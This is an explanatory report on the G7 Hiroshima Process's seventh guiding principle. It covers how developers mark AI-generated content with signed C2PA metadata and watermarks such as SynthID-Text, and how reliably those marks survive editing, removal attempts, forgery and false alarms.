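# Watermarking and content provenance under the G7 Hiroshima Process: guiding principle seven

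## What the principle asks for and where its wording came from

Guiding principle seven of the Hiroshima AI Process is a voluntary standard for organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part, uses the principle to ask developers to mark what their systems generate and give people a way to recognise it. Watermarking, which places a signal in the content itself, is one of several techniques the principle mentions.

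The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, and RTÉ reported that its remit ranged from copyright to disinformation. On 30 October 2023 the leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a longer Code of Conduct that turns them into actions for developers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists both. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day, calls on developers to commit to the Code. On 1 December the G7's digital and technology ministers (2023) extended the principles to "all AI actors", including those who deploy or use AI systems, and added that users of open-source AI are not exempt.

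The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is not law, so no regulator enforces principle seven and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The preamble describes the Code as "voluntary guidance", leaves each jurisdiction to apply it in its own way, and asks organisations to follow it while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The G7 did promise monitoring tools, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the Code. One of the questionnaire's seven sections covers provenance, as *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains. The EU's AI Act, a separate instrument, contains a similar duty that is legally binding.

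### Four ways to identify AI-generated content

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the available techniques in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). Four of them matter for principle seven: signed metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and labels.

Metadata is descriptive information that accompanies a file, such as the date of creation or the name of the tool. Anyone who copies the file can alter its metadata, so a developer who wants people to trust the metadata adds a digital signature. The developer uses a secret key to compute a code from the content and metadata together, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. A valid signature shows who signed the metadata, but not whether the metadata is true. The best-known format for signed metadata comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. Signed metadata is also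 easy to lose, because social media platforms often strip it from uploads and pasted text has no file to carry it.

A watermark is embedded in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it travels with the content. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photograph, but most of the work on AI output concerns imperceptible ones, which only a detector can find. A watermark may carry a message, such as the name of a model. One that carries no message and can only be detected as present or absent is called a zero-bit watermark.

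Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The developer computes a compact description of each output, stores it, and later compares a suspect copy with the store. A cryptographic hash no longer matches after even the smallest edit, while a perceptual hash stays similar after compression or cropping. NIST treats fingerprints mainly as a way to find metadata stored in an outside repository. A more ambitious service would keep its past generations and check new content against them, but NIST noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied the effectiveness, scale or privacy of this approach in any depth.

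A label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. It may be based on one of the other techniques or only on the publisher's word. The term causes some confusion. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* says the G7 agreed on "a labelling system" for AI-generated content, although labels come last in principle seven, in its most weakly worded sentence.

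### The requests, one by one

Principle seven of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* consists of a heading and two short paragraphs. It contains four requests of quite different strength.

Developers should have provenance mechanisms for content created with their own systems. The heading limits this with "where technically feasible", and the paragraph below it with "where appropriate and technically feasible". A developer can therefore decline because marking is either technically infeasible or inappropriate, and the G7 neither defines these terms nor appoints anyone to rule on them. NIST found watermarking most developed for images and considers text significantly harder, because a short passage has few places to hide a signal and light rewriting weakens it. The maker of a text-only chatbot could therefore more plausibly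 argue infeasibility than the maker of an image generator. The heading also calls for "reliable" mechanisms but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or which edits a mark must survive. Watermarking is only an example ("such as"), so a developer who attaches signed metadata without a watermark still meets the wording.

The second request is that the mark contain "an identifier of the service or model that created the content", though not user information. This is the most definite part of the principle. It has no feasibility clause of its own and applies whenever there are provenance data. The words "need not include" allow a developer to leave user data out but do not forbid including them. This matters most for imperceptible watermarks, which engineers design to persist without people noticing them. A zero-bit watermark carries no identifier, strictly speaking, but if only one company's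 detector responds to it, a positive result still identifies the company. The sensible reading is that this satisfies the purpose of the request, at least down to the level of the service, although it would not distinguish two models from the same company unless each had its own key.

Under the principle, organisations "should also endeavor to develop tools or APIs" (an API is an interface through which other software can send queries) so that users can find out whether particular content came from that organisation's system. "Endeavor" requires only an effort, so a developer who has worked on a detector and released nothing can say that it endeavoured. The G7 also does not define "users". If the word means only the developer's own customers, the tool is of little help to a newspaper or a voter with a suspicious video. To be useful, the request has to cover anyone who comes across the content.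 Even then, each tool would identify only one developer's output, so someone with an image of unknown origin would have to try the tools one after another, a burden NIST also points out.

The last request concerns conversations more than content. The G7 encourages developers to use labels or disclaimers, "where possible and appropriate", so that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Examples include a notice at the top of a chat window or a voice agent that introduces itself as an AI. A caption on a generated photograph instead falls under the "other techniques" in the principle's heading. "Encouraged" is the weakest verb in the principle, which is a little odd, since a disclaimer in a chat window is technically the easiest item on the list.

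The principle's wording leaves so much room that it is hard to show that a developer has clearly breached it. A company would be in breach if it generated images for millions of people with no mark, no tool for identifying them and no explanation, but not if it marked images, left text unmarked and gave a technical reason for the difference. A developer's reasons therefore matter nearly as much to compliance as its mechanisms.

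### What the Code of Conduct and principle ten add

Action seven of the G7 Code repeats the principle almost word for word. It corrects an error (the principle has "content authentication such provenance mechanisms", with a word missing) and adds a sentence under which organisations should collaborate and invest in research, "as appropriate", to advance the field. Under the Code, a developer who relies on these mechanisms being infeasible therefore also has a loosely worded responsibility to help make them feasible.

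In principle ten, the G7 asks organisations to contribute to international technical standards and best practices, "including for watermarking". Action ten of the Code adds content authentication and provenance mechanisms to the work for standards bodies, and encourages interoperable standards that help users distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Action seven does not call for interoperability. If each developer builds a private tool for its own output, people will have to check content with each tool separately unless there is a shared standard.

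Deployers and other users get a much shorter version of principle seven. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, of December 2023, repeats only the heading, to be applied "when and as relevant and appropriate", and the ministers concede that some elements can apply only to developers. For example, a broadcaster that uses someone else's image generator cannot build a watermark into the model. It can leave existing marks in place, but the G7 does not say so explicitly.

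### From the White House commitments to the G7 text

Much of the wording is older than the Hiroshima documents. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The fifth is about marking AI-generated content.

| Point | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
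| Content | "audio or visual content" | "content", with no medium named |
| Means | "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" | "reliable" authentication and provenance mechanisms, "such as watermarking or other techniques" |
| Identifier | "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" | the same eleven words |
| User data | no need for "identifying user information" | no need for "user information" |
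| Checking tool | companies "will also develop tools or APIs" | organisations "should also endeavor to develop tools or APIs" |
| Feasibility limit | none | "where technically feasible" |
| Exclusions | models no stronger than the mid-2023 frontier; systems older than the company's watermark; content easy to tell from reality or to recognise as the company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice | none by name, but "where appropriate" |
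| Notice of interaction with AI | none | labels or disclaimers, "where possible and appropriate" |

Eleven identical words in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence, and other parts of the G7 texts also resemble the companies' commitments. Principle three repeats commitment six, on public reporting of "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", almost unchanged, and commitment eight, on society's greatest challenges, reappears as principle nine. Action ten of the Code contains a provision close to the companies' pledge to work with standards bodies on a framework for distinguishing AI content from content made by users. In the same document as these commitments, the White House had announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 working group clearly had the American text before it, though this does not establish who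 in the group did the drafting.

The largest change concerns text, because the companies had promised to mark only sound and pictures. The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) quotes an official saying that the watermark pledge "applies to audio and visual content". That limit was gone by 7 September 2023, when the G7's digital and technology ministers (2023) published a list of ten possible principles. Item (g) referred to "AI-generated content" of any kind, but it was a single line that did not mention provenance or include the words "reliable" or "where technically feasible". The European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* went out to stakeholders on 13 October, and by the end of that month the principle had its final form, with the provenance language and the feasibility clause.

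The plain wording of principle seven covers text, because it drops the White House's limit to audio and images, which the drafters had available as a model. But the G7 never names text explicitly, and the feasibility clause matters most for text. A developer of a language model should treat text as within the principle, rather than assume the White House's limit still applies, and be ready to defend any decision not to mark it.

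The G7 wording is also weaker but broader than the White House commitments in other respects. The companies said they would build checking tools, whereas the G7 asks organisations to try. The White House commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than mid-2023 models such as GPT-4 or, for images, DALL-E 2, and only systems released after the company had developed its watermark. The G7 addresses the "most advanced" systems in general, without naming a threshold, and includes universities and public bodies among the organisations that may develop them.

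### Executive Order 14110 and the NIST report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued the principles. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines watermarking as embedding information, "which is typically difficult to remove", into AI outputs to verify their authenticity, origin or later changes. Those outputs include photos, videos, audio clips and text, and the order's definition of "synthetic content" also includes text. The US definition does not establish what all seven governments meant, but it does show that one of them considered text something that could be watermarked when the principles were issued.

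Section 4.5 of the order, on synthetic content, assigned tasks to federal agencies and did not require companies to mark anything. Within 240 days the Secretary of Commerce had to report on standards and methods for authenticating content and tracking its provenance, for labelling and detecting synthetic content, and for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. The report also had to cover testing software for these purposes. Guidance on existing tools was due 180 days after the report. Another 180 days later the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own content, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider taking the guidance into account.

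NIST released a draft of the report in April 2024 and the final version, AI 100-4, in November. The report surveys techniques and sets no requirements. NIST concludes that no technique is a comprehensive solution on its own. It suggests combining a robust watermark, which is likely to survive as content moves across platforms, with signed metadata, which gives more information to those who still receive it. NIST and the G7 use "content authentication" in nearly opposite senses, which matters to anyone using the report to interpret principle seven. NIST uses the phrase to mean establishing that content is authentic, in the sense of not synthetic, while the G7 uses it for mechanisms that help people identify AI-generated content.

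President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to immediately review all actions agencies had taken under the revoked order. Any unfinished task in section 4.5 lost its legal basis. AI 100-4 was not binding, and in 2026 it remains usable as a technical reference. The July 2023 commitments did not depend on the order. According to the White House text, the companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, with no indication of whose regulations would count.

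Principle seven does not depend on American law. The group of governments supporting the Hiroshima Process had grown to 57 countries and one region when Bogen and colleagues reviewed it in January 2026.

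## How to mark AI-generated content: signed metadata and watermarks

A developer who sets out to follow principle seven will mostly choose between signed metadata and watermarks, or combine them.

### How C2PA signs a generated image

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) illustrates the C2PA format with an image from an invented product, Fabrikam Text2Image version 3.5.

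Before the product delivers the file, it writes a set of statements about the image, which C2PA calls assertions. Every record needs at least two, one of which is a list of actions. For a new image, the first action is `c2pa.created`, which includes the time of creation, a `softwareAgent` field with the product's name and version, and a `digitalSourceType` field. The value of `digitalSourceType` comes from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means a model generated the whole image. A product that uses AI to alter an existing photograph starts with `c2pa.opened` instead and refers back to the photograph. It can also record the coordinates of the altered area.

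The other required assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding, ties the record to the file. The product computes a cryptographic hash of the image file, excluding the bytes that will hold the record, and stores the result.

The product then creates a claim, which lists all the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with its private key. If anyone later changes the pixels, an assertion or the claim, a hash or the signature will no longer match. The signature comes with an X.509 certificate, in which a certification authority confirms which organisation holds the key. Websites use the same kind of certificate for secure connections. The product should also obtain a time stamp from an independent service. According to the C2PA technical specification (2026), a record without a time stamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. The assertions, claim and signature together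 make up the Content Credential, which the product embeds in the image file.

Anyone can issue themselves a certificate in any name, so readers need a reason to trust the authority behind it. C2PA therefore publishes a trust list of certification authorities that meet its requirements. C2PA (2025) explains that the list is now part of a conformance programme in which makers of signing software also accept a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet its security requirements. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it had qualified.

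When somebody opens the image in software that reads C2PA, the software checks the record and classes it as "well-formed" if it follows the format. A "valid" record also has a correct signature, no changes since signing, and a certificate that had neither expired nor been revoked. A "trusted" record's certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list. The software separately hashes the image again and compares the result with the stored hash. OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives a sample result for one of OpenAI's images, with the state "trusted", the issuer "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model "gpt-image" and a generation time on the evening of 27 July 2026.

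### Which fields identify the service or model

Principle seven asks for an identifier of the service or model, and a Content Credential has several places for one.

| Field | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| `softwareAgent` | Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5 | the service or tool |
| `modelName` and `modelIdentifier` | Fabrikam AI 2.0, with a web address for the model | the model |
| Name in the certificate | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | the company that signed |
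| `digitalSourceType` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | no particular system, only the use of generative AI |

C2PA's minimum for a new AI image includes the `softwareAgent` field, so a developer who meets that minimum also meets the G7's request. The model fields belong to an optional assertion, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, which requires only the type of model, so a developer could attach the assertion without naming the model.

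The developer should put the identifier in the claim's "created" list, which holds assertions that the signer makes itself. The claim's other list, "gathered", holds information the signer has only collected, such as text typed by a user, and C2PA does not attribute it to the signer.

The format can hold far more than the principle calls for, including the user's prompt. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises developers to obtain consent before embedding them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, records much less. Its *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a signed note that Claude may have made or processed the file, with no information that identifies the user. The note identifies the service but doesn't show whether Claude drew the picture or only converted it.

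### How the record gets lost and how to find it again

A screenshot copies the pixels on the screen into a new file without the Content Credential. Converting a file to another format usually drops the record too if the converter does not support C2PA. Even if the converter copied the record, the new file would have different bytes, so the hash would no longer match. Resizing or compression by a social media platform breaks the match in the same way.

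C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and look it up using the content itself. A developer can embed an identifier in the image's pixels as a watermark. Someone who finds a stripped copy of the image can then extract the identifier and send it to the repository, which returns the record. The repository doesn't need to store the image. The developer has to embed the watermark before hashing the file, because the watermark changes the pixels.

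Software can also use a fingerprint of the stripped copy to find the record. Near matches can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way. C2PA has standardised how software queries a repository, but in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right repository.

A watermark can also serve as an independent signal that doesn't rely on a repository. OpenAI uses SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, in this way. OpenAI's checking tool reports the Content Credential and the watermark separately, and either can be present without the other.

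### How SynthID-Text marks text

Pasted text has no file to carry metadata, so the C2PA specification lets software hide the record among the letters as invisible Unicode characters. But changing one word would break the hard binding, and any program that cleans up the text could delete the record. Anthropic and OpenAI place the mark in the choice of words and add no hidden characters to their text.

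A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each candidate and then draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and the choice hardly matters to the reader. A watermark replaces the source of randomness in this draw with one that the developer can reconstruct later.

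Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes SynthID-Text. At each step, the software combines the secret key with the few preceding tokens and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which gives every candidate token a score. In the simplest version, the score is 0 or 1. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same scores, but the scores look random to anyone without the key.

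The model then draws several candidates for the next word from its own probabilities, and the software runs a knockout tournament among them. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and a coin toss settles ties. Every round uses a fresh set of scores. The winner of the tournament becomes the next word. Since the model drew every candidate, the tournament can't select a word that the model would not have used.

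#### A tournament with one round

The smallest tournament has two draws and one round. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5. If "overcast" has a score of 1 and "grey" a score of 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so it appears three times in four. If the scores are the other way round, "grey" appears three times in four. If the scores are equal, each word appears half the time. These cases balance out over many contexts, so each word keeps its overall probability of 0.5. Yet the chosen words have a score of 1 more often than they would by chance.

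How much more often depends on how often the two draws differ. They are the same word with probability Σp², where p stands for the probability of each candidate word and the sum runs over all of them. The tournament then has nothing to choose between, and the expected score is 0.5. When the draws differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words have a 0, which happens one time in four, so the expected score is 0.75. Together:

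expected score = 0.5 × Σp² + 0.75 × (1 − Σp²) = 0.75 − 0.25Σp²

The expected score is 0.625 with two equally likely words and 0.725 with ten. If one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%, it falls to about 0.545. When only one word is possible, the score is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, so there is no signal. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia".

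The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the language model. It recalculates the score of each word and takes the average. Unmarked text should average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each word. If a marked passage of n words averages 0.6, its distance from chance, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n) = 0.2√n

| Length | z | Chance that unmarked text scores at least as high |
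|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.4 | about 1 in 10 |
| 200 words | 2.8 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 800 words | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million |

Doubling z requires a passage four times as long. Under these simplified assumptions, a result from 50 words is nearly useless, while one from 800 words is unlikely to be a coincidence.

#### More rounds, and the test on Gemini

The deployed method uses more rounds, so each word contributes several scores. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 in their main set-up. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion draws per word, so the software calculates the effect on the probabilities directly. The gain shrinks with each round because more of the surviving candidates are copies of the same word, and there is no gain when only one word is possible.

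Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark harmed quality by applying it to part of the live traffic of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Across nearly 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between responses with the watermark and those without. People who compared answers side by side in a smaller controlled study also saw no difference in quality. The live test is good evidence that the watermark does no noticeable harm in ordinary chat, although most users never rate an answer and thumbs ratings are a crude measure of quality.

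Anthropic's watermark is zero-bit. A positive result suggests that Claude was involved, but it doesn't show which Claude model was used or whether Claude wrote the text or only edited it.

#### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain. OpenAI explains that at each step the system prepares several adjusted sets of word probabilities, which average out to the model's original ones. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, for instance, one of two sets might give them 0.7 and 0.3, and the other 0.3 and 0.7. The key selects a set, and the model makes a fresh random draw from it. The detector looks for words that the selected sets favoured.

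The remaining random draw lets the same prompt produce different answers. OpenAI says it built textGrain to have more control over the balance between this variety and the strength of the watermark. It also says that in its own tests, textGrain identified at least as much watermarked text as SynthID did. OpenAI plans to release the method as open source.

### How image and audio watermarks work

An image has far more room for a signal than a paragraph because small changes to many pixels are invisible. SynthID for images marks the finished picture. One neural network, the encoder, slightly alters pixel values across the image, and another, the decoder, detects the alteration. Engineers train the two together, using software to crop, compress or otherwise distort the marked images, until the decoder can find the mark despite the distortion and people can't see it. The decoder can then check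 an image without the unmarked original or the model that generated it.

The encoder works on finished images, so it can mark images from any generator. This allowed OpenAI to add Google DeepMind's watermark to its own images in May 2026. For video, an encoder can mark individual frames.

Audio watermarks follow the same principle. A typical encoder converts the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then changes the spectrogram slightly and converts it back into sound. The decoder searches a recording for that change. OpenAI has added SynthID to its generated audio since July 2026 and describes the mark as inaudible. As with text, length affects detection. Clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results, and the detector may miss the mark in a shorter one.

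### Which method suits which content

| Content | Suitable method | In use in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Content Credential and watermark | OpenAI uses both; Google uses SynthID, with Content Credentials on some images; Anthropic uses Content Credentials |
| Audio | Watermark, plus a Content Credential where the format allows | OpenAI and Google use SynthID |
| Video | Content Credential and watermark | Google uses SynthID; OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator |
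| PDF | Content Credential | OpenAI uses Content Credentials |
| Long text | Watermark in the choice of words | Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, OpenAI textGrain, and Google SynthID-Text |
| Short text | Label | The same text watermarks, often too weak to detect |
| Code | Label, such as a comment in the file | The same text watermarks, mostly in comments and other free choices |

For images, a developer can follow NIST's suggestion and use both signed metadata and a watermark, as OpenAI does. Anthropic's image files have only the Content Credential, so a screenshot of one carries no mark from Anthropic.

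The three companies differ most in their coverage of text. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced text watermarks to comply with the EU's AI Act, but Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists every current Claude model as covered, both in Anthropic's own products and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. This fits the formula above, because a setting that concentrates probability on one word raises Σp² and weakens the signal.

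OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Businesses that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is not automatic. Google watermarks text from the Gemini app and website, Search Engine Journal reports. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has also released its watermark as open source for use with Hugging Face, a widely used platform for open models. Smaller developers therefore do not have to invent their own.

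Short text and code are still hard to watermark. With code, replacing one term with another often breaks the program. OpenAI notes that the EU Code of Practice exempts code snippets and outputs of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. A developer who leaves such content unmarked can cite a sound technical reason under principle seven's feasibility clause. That reason doesn't apply to long prose, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already watermark in products people use every day.

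## How reliably the marks can be read: editing, removal, forgery and false alarms

A developer could read the G7's request for "reliable" marks in four ways: the mark should survive ordinary handling, such as compression by a messaging app; it should withstand deliberate attempts to remove it; outsiders should be unable to forge it; or the detector should rarely report a mark in content that never had one. A watermark can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

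A detector gives each item a score and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more marked items but also has a higher false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. A detection rate therefore means little unless the tester also gives the false positive rate.

### Ordinary handling and light editing

The best image watermarks hold up well to everyday changes, such as compression, simple geometric changes and image effects. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had put SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The paper compares SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, with other watermarks that software adds to finished images. After a wide range of everyday changes, and with every detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%,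 SynthID-O missed the fewest marks on average. Human raters also saw the fewest flaws in its images.

Google DeepMind ran this test on its own product and chose the changes by hand. Gowal and colleagues themselves note that researchers disagree on which changes to test. An average can also hide one kind of change that destroys the mark, so developers reporting on principle seven should give a result for each kind.

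Other image watermarks are much weaker. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) presents a watermark for people who can request images from a generator but cannot change how it works. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the detector had a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it would wrongly flag one unmarked image in five. At that rate, the setting that detected the most marked images found 88.8% of them before editing, and 74.6% of those detections survived editing. Only about 66% of the marked images were therefore detected both before and after editing. This setting put more information into the mark, which made it easier to detect but more sensitive to edits.

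Text marks survive copying and pasting, but rewording quickly weakens them. OpenAI published results for its textGrain watermark in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for unedited passages about psychology. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article from a Chinese science newspaper, gives the full results for texts in which testers replaced some words with synonyms. All the figures are for a target false positive rate of 1%.

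| Text | Marks found |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words), unedited | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced | 17% |

OpenAI found "substantially lower" rates for mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words. The French developer Mistral set a stricter false positive rate of 0.1% for its own text watermark and still detected 91–95% of marks, according to its *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026). These results show that a developer can put a detectable mark in a few hundred words of ordinary prose, provided nobody rewrites much of it. They can't be used to rank the two watermarks, because the companies tested different texts.

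### Deliberate removal

Generative editing, in which an AI model redraws part or all of a picture, damages watermarks more than compression or cropping does. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, cites research in which such editing broke watermarks designed to survive conventional distortions. It also cites near-perfect removal of image and audio watermarks with very little loss of quality. Someone who only wants a new background may remove a mark without knowing it was there. Researchers have started to test the effects of generative editing separately, for instance in the benchmark *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026).

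Newer watermarks can be easier to attack than older ones. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compared recent watermarks based on neural networks with an older, classic method. The older method resisted sophisticated attacks better and was still robust to common edits.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the content. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an altered text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make changes with a fair chance of preserving quality, and that a long enough series of these changes can lead to practically any other good answer.

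The proof depends on the false positive rate. A request for an essay has an enormous number of good answers, and a detector that seldom flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of them. An attacker who can move freely among the good answers will therefore almost certainly reach one without the mark, and does not need the secret key to do so. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three existing text watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

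The assumptions are weakest for prompts with only a few good answers, but those prompts also leave little room for a text watermark. The assumptions are plausible for long prose and pictures, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Future watermarks seem unlikely to avoid the result entirely.

Whether evasion matters for principle seven depends on whom the mark is for. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* suggests aiming only to make evasion hard enough that people can identify most AI-generated content. Watermarks would then mainly cover popular models and be of limited use when the stakes are high. SynthID-Text builds on a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, who accepts that people can remove text watermarks with a little extra work. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he nevertheless welcomes their use and recommends the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's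 argument that they do more good than harm. He also has hopes for watermarks based on the meaning of a text, which should be harder to remove but have no theoretical guarantee.

This reply is convincing for everyday use, because most people who forward a generated picture have no reason to attack its watermark. Zhang and colleagues prove what a determined attacker can do, but their proof does not show how many people will try. The reply is much weaker for organised fraud or election disinformation, where the people responsible have every reason to attack watermarks. Young and colleagues expect nation-state attackers to defeat watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints.

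California's AI Transparency Act calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, an aim that Young and colleagues consider unrealistic. Principle seven has no such wording. A developer can reasonably take "reliable" to mean that a mark survives everyday changes and takes some effort to remove, because a demand for unremovable marks would conflict with the principle's feasibility clause.

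### Forgery

A forger who makes a picture look like one developer's output damages that developer's reputation and misleads anyone who checks the picture. Signed metadata offers good protection against this, because a convincing fake needs a signing key that the forger should not have. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that people can remove such a record but "cannot easily fake or alter" it.

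Watermarks have no comparable signature. A watermark that survives editing will also survive an edit that changes the meaning of a picture. A positive result therefore shows that the developer's system was involved at some point, but not that it produced everything now in the picture. The benchmark *WARP* (2026) examines whether a second watermark can overwrite the first without spoiling the image. If it can, a checker might credit the picture to the wrong company.

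Public detectors add to the risk because attackers can learn from their results, so developers have a good security reason to limit access. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a detector accepts. Young and colleagues want further safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. These restrictions conflict with principle seven, which calls for checking tools. Aaronson writes that Google's limits on its text detector made the watermark of little use to academics who want to check students' work. OpenAI does let anyone check images and audio.

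### Microsoft's study of combined methods

Young and colleagues at Microsoft examined how much a checker can conclude from several kinds of evidence together. They assumed that a company generates and signs an image, video or recording in a secure data centre, attaches a Content Credential, embeds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. They also assumed that the watermark and the fingerprint both lead back to a stored copy of the Content Credential. After working through known attacks and errors, they identified 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 justify high confidence, and the first two rows of this table cover them.

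| What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A valid Content Credential in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored Content Credential, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored Content Credential, but the hash does not match | Low, because somebody has changed the content |
| Only a matching fingerprint | Lowest |
| Nothing | None |

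A watermark can lead to high confidence only when a file has lost its Content Credential but its content is unchanged. A screenshot or compressed copy fails the hash check even if the watermark is still readable. Fingerprints never provide high confidence because different items can have similar fingerprints, and Young and colleagues recommend them mainly for human investigators.

This ranking follows because Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, uses "confidence" to mean that the file is the one the company signed and that its record is unchanged. Principle seven concerns a simpler question, whether a particular system created the content. A clear watermark in a cropped picture can be good evidence that it did if the detector's false positive rate is low enough.

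Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, in which real content looks synthetic or synthetic content looks real. For example, somebody could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph, and the tool would correctly record that AI altered it. A website that shows only "AI-generated or modified" will then cast doubt on a real event, although nobody forged anything. The remedy is to show readers which area changed and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

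In the opposite case, an AI-generated image carries a false statement that a camera took it, signed with a stolen certificate. A careful checker can reject the image once somebody has reported the theft and C2PA has updated its trust list. Until then, the image may pass as authentic.

Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to investigators. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also hide most watermarks that survive a screenshot, the case where watermarks are most useful. OpenAI's public tool instead reports a watermark even when the Content Credential is gone. That seems closer to the purpose of principle seven, as long as the tool explains what the result means.

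### False alarms in large collections

A small false positive rate can still produce many false alarms when marked items are rare. Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 carry a developer's watermark, and the detector finds 95% of the marked ones.

| False positive rate | Marks correctly found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
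| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 950 | about 1 | about 99.9% |

At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in Google DeepMind's test, about half the alarms in this collection would be false. If half the images had marks, the same detector would find 475,000 of them and raise only 500 false alarms. A newspaper checking one suspicious picture is often closer to the second case, because it already has some reason to suspect AI.

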